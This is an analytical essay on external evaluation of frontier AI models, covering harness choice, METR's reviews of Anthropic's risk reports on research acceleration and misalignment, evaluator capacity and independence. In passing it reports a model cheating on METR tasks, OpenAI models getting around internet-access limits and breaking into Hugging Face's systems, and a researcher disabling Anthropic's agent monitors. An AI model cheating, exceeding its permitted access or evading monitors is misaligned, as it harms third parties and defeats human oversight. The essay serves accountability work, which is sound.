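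In January 2026, METR (2026) added new tasks to its time-horizon tests and moved them from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models under the new setup. Without these re-estimates, nobody could have compared models tested before the switch with models tested after it. Most of the results stayed within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring, though the intervals can be wide enough to hide substantial changes.

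A fixed harness is a poor basis for saying that a model can't do something. OpenAI says that testing a model's maximum ability requires the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have. It calls avoidable weakness in the set-up "a measurement failure". It also says that if performance is still rising when the budget runs out, evaluators should report the score as a lower bound. This demanding standard should apply equally to a developer that reports a model as safely below a threshold.

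An outside evaluator checking such a claim should use both approaches, starting with the developer's own harness. Suppose a developer reports a score of 18 per cent, below a threshold of 25. The evaluator re-runs the test exactly and gets 19, then tries a stronger harness and gets 31. The first result makes a mistake in running the test unlikely, and the second shows that the developer's harness was too weak. The 19 alone would seem to confirm that the model was below the threshold. If the evaluator had only the 31, the developer could blame some unexplained difference in set-up, as Epic did when the University of Michigan tested its sepsis model.

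### Codex as a common baseline

OpenAI asks outside evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to include at least one run in Codex, because it considers Codex closer to what users will have than a bare connection to the model. This should improve elicitation, since OpenAI knows which features help its models and an outsider with two weeks for testing may not discover them. A common baseline also makes it easier to see whether two evaluators disagree because of their harnesses.

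If OpenAI and an evaluator both run a test in Codex, any fault in Codex affects both scores. For instance, its summaries might leave out a password that the model found early in an attack and needed hours later. Both testers would then report that the model can't complete long attacks. The command-line version of Codex is open source, so evaluators can look for such faults, but they may not think to look if their score matches OpenAI's.

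OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible fixed harness for comparing models from different companies. This is harder to justify, because a tool that OpenAI develops may suit its own models better and could make a rival's model look weak. OpenAI also allows for a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance, which would be fairer.

The request is reasonable as a minimum for testing OpenAI's own models, provided that evaluators also use a harness OpenAI did not build and publish both results. A higher score outside Codex would show that the baseline had understated the model's capability. The comparison could be just as useful for studying behaviour. METR was using its own harness when it recorded an unusually high rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, and it believes that a harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Running the same tasks in Codex would help show how much of the cheating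 came from the model and how much from METR's set-up.

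## Outside reviews of developers' own data and reasoning

Besides test scores, a developer's case that a model is safe may include staff surveys, internal records, forecasts and argument, which outsiders can check only through evidence review. During 2026, METR reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are. Most of this work examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

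The answer matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could produce a dangerous model before having the safeguards to contain it. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for AI-assisted research.

### The February survey

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of the model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR (2026) published a survey about AI at work in May. It asked separately about speed and the value of what people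 produced, and called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. This probably mattered less than the sample size. Suppose a company asks 20 staff whether a model could replace a researcher, and all 20 say no. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 14 per cent of such staff might still say yes. If one of the 20 never answered, the limit rises only to 15 per cent. But readers of a published summary can't see a miscount, and repeating the survey and collecting new answers wouldn't reveal it.

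METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had considered what would happen if a model completely automated research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before then, which could also contribute to a catastrophe.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. The lack of such reports is evidence only once many people are using a model, so it couldn't have informed the decision to release Opus 4.6 and will never be available for a model the company doesn't release.

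In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning its models scored too high for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, though less confidently. An outside re-run of these tests would only produce another high score. Anthropic had to look at other signs, such as how fast its models were improving and how much of its work they did. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the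 company's production software.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, the current version, took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company assessment can find the research threshold met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that Anthropic achieves in one year what would otherwise take two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

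In its public report that month, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version that was less definite, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

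METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators (early signs of faster progress) implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The criticism is fair. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.3, and nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

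METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by 15 July, the last date the August report covered. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

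METR did not use "plausible" to mean "probable". Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. The two organisations disagreed more over how much the public should have been told about the uncertainty than over the state of Anthropic's research.

### The index behind METR's estimate

On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gave its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and results that software can grade.

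The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's original index combines many benchmarks into a single number. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model gains more from doing well on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them.

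The table combines figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
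| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| An earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The wide range under other analysis choices comes largely from the scale. An index of ability has no natural unit like the metre, so the size of each step depends on assumptions about how difficult the tasks are. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. Progress has doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. But the last model's score depends heavily on the difficulty assigned to the tasks that only it can do. If a different assumption puts its score at 121, progress has barely changed, from 10 points a year to 11. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the data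 can't be used to determine which scale is right.

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Even so, it runs well above and below 2, so the index alone can't show whether progress has doubled.

Including unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, with progress at the same rate before and after. The newer internal models don't fit that account. Outsiders working only from public releases would therefore have had good reason to doubt the acceleration.

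Including other developers' models, by contrast, lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR gives two possible reasons. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, in which case part of the later rise was only the scores catching up. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The first explanation would mean 1.9 is too high, while the second would give less reason to lower it.

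The choice of starting period matters too, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace both with what the company would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it made without such help. METR's estimate of 1.9 compares the current pace with an average. In an invented example where the average was 10 points a year and the fastest extended pace was 13, a current pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.5 times the fastest. METR's estimate therefore can't be compared directly with the threshold of 2.

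### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI tested for acceleration across the industry by fitting several types of curve to past results and checking which best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The curves don't show how much AI helped researchers develop this new technique.

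METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the most important. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Lorica (2026) calls this estimate tentative in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

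A guess of 80 per cent easily meets the policy's requirement that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. But it could also mean that progress is less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, the company would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without it. AI would then have raised the pace by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. In this example, progress meets the threshold only if the company leaves hiring and other changes out of the pace it would expect without AI.

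Measures of how fast staff work can also be mistaken for measures of how fast models improve. Anthropic stated that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that each researcher's total output had more than doubled. The calculation assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what question staff had answered to produce another of Anthropic's productivity figures, and how long they had spent answering it. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

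A twelvefold gain for staff could be compatible with a doubling of progress. Cotra (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the two had contributed equally and computing power kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and computing power for experiments is unchanged, researchers' work must rise by the square of that improvement, or ninefold. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

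Cotra notes that this is close to the staff's own figure of 12. The match only weakly supports either number, because her estimate depends on simple assumptions about how research works and the staff voted with emoji. The argument is more useful as a warning that a large gain in personal productivity may not produce an equally large gain in progress.

### A threshold met by expectation

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She was judging the position in November, so her conclusion doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned the other way about July.

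Anthropic's statements changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". It said the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

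The policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. Zinner argues that the rule is sensible because the research behind a trend in benchmark scores is over by the time the trend is clear, so a company that waited for proof would be applying its safeguards to finished work. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That does not contradict the announcement, which concerned the company's expected progress rather than a single model.

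It isn't clear how much METR's work influenced the decision. Before METR published anything, Anthropic had said it might soon meet the threshold, but METR had been discussing the evidence with Anthropic's staff since August.

An expectation is also harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Once those models exist, METR could compare the forecasts with the results, which would show whether Anthropic's forecasts are good enough to support a safety decision.

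Wrongly concluding that the threshold has been met is less dangerous than the opposite error, because meeting it commits Anthropic to more caution. Its plans include recording critical AI development work and looking for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. But the company says it is still "evaluating the implications".

### The same rating for different reasons

The August report also covered misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its assessment on the claims that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

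METR reviewed this case in October without running any tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

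This difference matters for the next model. Similar training might make the successor to a well-trained model safe too, but the argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe gets weaker with each improvement. METR's other work suggests that Anthropic's models are improving quickly. Reporting only that METR agreed with the rating would therefore leave out the warning that the rating might not last.

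The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. As with the speed-up of 1.97, the reviewers drew this conclusion by comparing Anthropic's internal writing with what it had published, and they could not have reached it by repeating a test.

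### What reviewers inherit from the developer

Reviewers who work from a developer's data also inherit the errors in that data. In September, METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a small number of its own tests. For the acceleration assessment, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

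If Anthropic had improved its harness in late 2025, scores would have risen faster from then on, and the index would have shown an acceleration, even if the models were improving at the old rate. There is no evidence that this happened, but the effect could be large, since a repaired test and a new harness more than doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. METR could check for this by running a few of the older and newer models on new tasks with one fixed harness. Even a small independent measurement like this would test the part of the evidence that METR had to take from Anthropic.

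The developer can also limit what reviewers examine. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the change, so readers know that the question is still open.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about the acceleration. METR could still publish the conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, including forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are also missing. Readers can argue about the index, but they can't check that attribution.

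Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such methods from its rivals, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted passage which reason applied.

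METR's rules on disclosure make the redactions less misleading. In November it had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on what was removed. Readers had less information in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR had not judged whether leaving it out was appropriate.

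Readers who know where evidence is missing still can't examine it. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous about the result. When 70 teams analysed the same brain scans, they often reached different answers, so another group might also interpret Anthropic's records differently. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full assessment. Anthropic could take the more limited step of showing the same unredacted evidence to a second evaluator, who could reach a conclusion before seeing METR's. This would test METR's judgement without giving useful information to Anthropic's competitors, but an error in Anthropic's data would mislead both evaluators.

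## Evidence on capacity: how few evaluators there are and what that does to replication

A second opinion on Anthropic's unredacted evidence would require another team able to judge it, and few such teams exist. METR, which did most of the outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, has about 35 employees according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), while Anthropic has thousands.

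### Who can test the strongest models

The other candidates include Redwood Research, the British and American government institutes, and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Many groups specialise: SecureBio in biology, Irregular in hacking and Apollo Research in deception. A developer that wants a second opinion on a particular risk may therefore find only one or two groups with the right experience.

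METR, at least, is shorter of people than of money. By August 2026, it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, including computing, that would pay a staff of 35 for about four years. But anyone who can test a frontier model could also work for a company that builds one, usually for more than a nonprofit pays.

The table shows how much staff time some recent projects took. The last row covers embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with almost the same access as an employee.

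| Project | People | Time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, early 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| Attacks on OpenAI's monitoring system, published October 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | 6 |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic | About 2.5 | 11 weeks | About 27 |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | Continuous | About 270 a year |

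METR supplied all of these people except one of the two at OpenAI, who came from Redwood Research. The figure of 270 assumes 45 working weeks a year. METR has 35 employees, so placing six at each of five developers, as it did at Anthropic, would leave five to raise money, maintain software and develop new tests.

Small teams also work slowly compared with the companies they study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered mid-February to mid-March, and METR published it in May. METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months, but only tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

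Outside evaluators have also usually had little time before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. More time at that stage would help with some faults but come too late for others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

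METR and Redwood Research then investigated the incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More staff would have solved the analysis problem, but only OpenAI could have given the investigators access to the model and the data.

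### Reviews in place of re-runs

METR's list of updates includes ten projects from October 2025 to early November 2026 that each concerned a single company. Six were reviews of a developer's reports or methods, two were tests of a new model before its release, and two were attacks on monitoring systems. METR described none of the ten as a re-run of a developer's own test.

The scarcity of evaluators is one reason METR reviewed risk reports rather than re-running Anthropic's tests. One person can read a risk report in a few days, while a faithful re-run needs the model, the harness, the graders and somebody to make them work together. But METR might have chosen reviews even with more evaluators, since Anthropic's best research tests had saturated and much of a risk report doesn't depend on benchmarks.

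Reviewing a developer's report takes less time than running tests, but the reviewer can judge only the evidence in the report. In its May review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR (2026) accepted the company's conclusion partly because METR had run its own tests on the same model. If evaluators stop running tests to save time, they will have no results of their own to compare with the developer's figures.

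Reviews can create extra work too. METR wrote two versions of that review, one of the report it had received and one of the report as it expected Anthropic to correct it. This let readers see what the review had changed, but it took more of a small team's time.

### The companies and risks that get less attention

Of the ten projects on METR's list, seven concerned Anthropic and three OpenAI. The list leaves out some work, including the acceleration assessment and the Hugging Face investigation, but these were about the same two companies. Google and Meta took part in the joint report in the spring, but no project on the list examined either company alone. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting them.

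The distribution of critical findings across companies reflects which companies give evaluators access as much as where the danger is. Anthropic publishes long risk reports and asks METR to criticise them, so there is more published criticism of Anthropic than of companies that publish little. Counting critical findings would therefore make the most open company look the most dangerous.

The joint report does not correct that impression, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. That probably made it easier for competitors to take part, but it also means nobody can use the report to decide which company most needs another evaluation.

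Some risks get less attention than others. METR concentrates on autonomous agents, sabotage and the automation of research. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments start with the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the models' alignment. They leave other topics for later, such as how well a company protects its models from theft. That order is reasonable given the recent incidents, but the public must rely on the developer's own account of each topic until it is assessed.

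### Shared methods and shared error

Many tests that METR does not run also use its methods. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that at least one government unit uses it. METR also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, invited people to help METR support governments or other auditors in carrying out "evaluation protocols we design".

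There are good reasons to share tools. A small institute can start testing sooner, and open code gives more people a chance to find its faults. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Evaluators who share tools or assumptions are more likely to miss the same mistakes. If three evaluators each have an independent 60 per cent chance of catching a dangerous mistake, together they catch 94 per cent. If 30 per cent of the mistakes lie in a tool or assumption all three share, and none of them can catch those, together they catch only 66 per cent. A government that treated their agreement as three independent confirmations would be far too confident.

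As with Codex, evaluators could keep the common tool and add a measurement that does not depend on it, but a team with two weeks will be tempted to skip the added measurement.

### What METR accepted in the spring pilot

Developers have no general obligation to let METR in, and METR has been frank about how this affected its joint report. METR lists the main concessions:

- A company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the publication of any of its private information.
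- A company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, but had no right to approve the report.

The last of these was an improvement, since some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The silent exit was a more serious weakness, because readers know that four companies stayed to the end but can't know whether a fifth joined and then left. If companies are more likely to leave when the findings are bad, the published findings will make the industry look better than it is. Unpublished drug trials bias the medical literature in the same way.

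METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced its judgement. It set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. These omissions may have done little harm, since many careful authors would cut such claims about anyone, but readers can't check because they don't know what METR cut. METR stands by its conclusions and recommends clearer standards for future assessments.

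### Gyges's case against METR as a check on Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators such as METR. He cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that METR could not do that job.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is not independent. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

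The second objection is that there are too few evaluators. Only some of METR's employees work directly on evaluations, and Gyges argues that so few people couldn't even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot of money. Its recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. The money for that programme came from Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits that this is impossible to prove.

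Finally, METR has no authority. A bank can't send its government examiner home, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access if it dislikes the results.

### How well the objections stand up

METR's published work is the best answer to the first objection. METR reviewed what Anthropic's February and August reports said about automated research, and both reviews were critical. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish either. However, readers can see only the criticisms METR published, and the spring pilot shows that it left some out.

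In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), of METR, proposes a more general safeguard: evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. People would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would no longer have to trust its judgement. This would work well against bias from friendship, since others can easily challenge a biased reading of public evidence. It would work less well when the developer redacts the evidence, as Anthropic did in the acceleration assessment.

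METR does not always meet this standard itself. Cotra says its report on the Hugging Face incident described the methods but did not include the prompts or the code. An outsider who wanted to repeat the analysis would lack those materials, and evaluators often complain of similar omissions in developers' reports.

The staffing objection is right that a small team cannot check everything, but it underestimates what such a team can find. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking its monitoring of AI agents. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One person can prove that a flaw exists, but showing that a company of thousands has no serious flaws would take far more people. The comparison with bank supervision suggests this second kind of assurance.

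An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so accepting some free tokens is unavoidable. But METR also uses the free tokens for research and engineering, which saves it money on its other work. It could address the financial part of the objection by paying for everything except the tests, which its recent fundraising should allow. The link through RAND is weaker evidence of dependence, because the $10 million passed through an organisation that Anthropic does not control and, if it is part of the $71 million, makes up about 14 per cent of that total.

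METR describes its role more modestly than Amodei's comparison with bank regulators does. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not meant to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Gyges blames METR for failing to correct the comparison. METR's post is a partial defence, but it long predates the comparison, and most readers in 2026 will not have seen it.

### The terms Anthropic offered in October

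A month after Gyges's essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories that the two sides set beforehand. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in one of these categories. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives Anthropic's examples, which are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but it may not reveal what was redacted.

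The table compares these terms with the spring pilot and with the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues.

| | Spring pilot | Embedded team at Anthropic | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Strongest internal models and selected private information | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, with reasons for any refusal |
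| Control over publication | No approval of the joint report, but silent exit | No veto | Evaluator keeps editorial control |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Agreed categories, which Anthropic interprets | Narrow right to remove sensitive information |
| Telling readers about redactions | Only if METR thought them highly relevant | METR may describe and criticise them | Evaluator states whether they affect the conclusions |
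| Serious concerns | No formal route described | No formal route described | Board or other oversight body, and eventually government |

These terms address much of Gyges's complaint about publication. A company that removes an embarrassing finding by calling it a detail of model architecture now risks a public statement from METR that the redaction was unjustified. That risk is a deterrent, but a weak one if METR needs the company's goodwill to stay.

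They do not answer the complaint about authority. METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release, and Anthropic chose to invite it. Gyges is therefore right that the arrangement is a poor substitute for a regulator. But the conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check is too strong if a check includes finding faults and telling the public about them, which METR has already done several times.

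Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Evaluators who work on the company's laptops in its offices depend on it in another way, but this arrangement also lets the company show them material that it would never send outside. Charnock and colleagues consider this physical control one of the main benefits of embedding evaluators. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Developers therefore have some reason to be reluctant to send their secrets to a small nonprofit.

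### Paying for more evaluators

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough to employ 800 people at $500,000 each, or more than 20 times METR's present staff. But the companies only expect to invest this much, and even a firm commitment could not quickly produce 800 experienced evaluators.

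Accenture's team will attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Its methods would be separate from METR's, which should make shared errors less likely. But Accenture earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with leading developers. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and that no standard exists for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

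A pooled fund would make evaluators less dependent on the companies that pay them. Every large developer would contribute, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and a board independent of all of them would choose the evaluator for each job. A company could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work or drop a harsh one. The industry would still supply the money, and unless a law required companies to contribute, they could threaten to withdraw. The board would also have very few evaluators to choose from at first. If METR were the only group able to assess some risk, the fund would pay METR to do it, and the social ties that Gyges describes would remain.

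Public money avoids some of these problems. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Charnock and colleagues suggest two smaller steps that are available sooner. The first is standard contracts, so that each assessment doesn't begin with weeks of negotiation, and the second is a member of the developer's staff to help the evaluators find what they need.

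### How the EPA re-tests carmakers' results

A regulator with limited capacity can check a sample of test results. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats about 15 to 20 per cent of carmakers' emissions and fuel-economy tests at its own laboratory in Michigan. It chooses some cars at random and others because it has reason to doubt their results. When the EPA tests a car, the EPA's result becomes the official one.

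Sampling deters cheating even though most results go unchecked. If the EPA re-tests 15 per cent of models at random, a false figure for one model has an 85 per cent chance of going undetected, but a company that reports false figures for ten models has only a 20 per cent chance of all ten going undetected.

The EPA's checks on carmakers' own measurements have caught inflated figures. In 2012 Hyundai and Kia lowered the advertised fuel economy of most of their recent models after the EPA's tests gave worse results than theirs. The checks did not catch Volkswagen, whose software recognised the official test wherever it took place. Selecting cars at random was not enough while the test was predictable, and in September 2015 the EPA told carmakers that it would also test cars under other driving conditions, without saying which.

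AI evaluators would have to adapt this approach. There are hundreds of car models a year but only a few new frontier AI models, so 15 per cent of them might be one model or none. Sampling individual results would be better. If a developer reported scores on 200 benchmarks and one in ten were wrong, 20 re-runs chosen at random would have a nearly 90 per cent chance of including at least one wrong score. Each re-run would still need the developer's harness and the right version of the model. Evaluators usually have to ask the developer for these, whereas the EPA has the legal power to demand a car.

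### Dividing ten weeks among eight models

Suppose an evaluator has ten weeks of staff time and eight new models, and the developers have reported that each model is below a danger threshold. Each independent measurement takes two weeks, so the evaluator can check five models. The table applies the earlier rule for when to replicate, with d, the chance that a check finds a dangerous error, set at 60 per cent. All the figures are invented.

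| Model | p | L | p × d × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new flagship, close to the threshold | 20% | 100 | 12.0 |
| B: new flagship from another company | 10% | 100 | 6.0 |
| C: open-weight model | 10% | 80 | 4.8 |
| D: flagship, far below the threshold | 5% | 100 | 3.0 |
| E: mid-sized model | 5% | 60 | 1.8 |
| F: small update to a flagship | 2% | 100 | 1.2 |
| G: small model | 2% | 50 | 0.6 |
| H: another small model | 1% | 50 | 0.3 |

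The evaluator should first remove any result that could not change a decision, such as one from a developer that has already promised full safeguards whatever the test finds. In this example, all eight decisions are still open.

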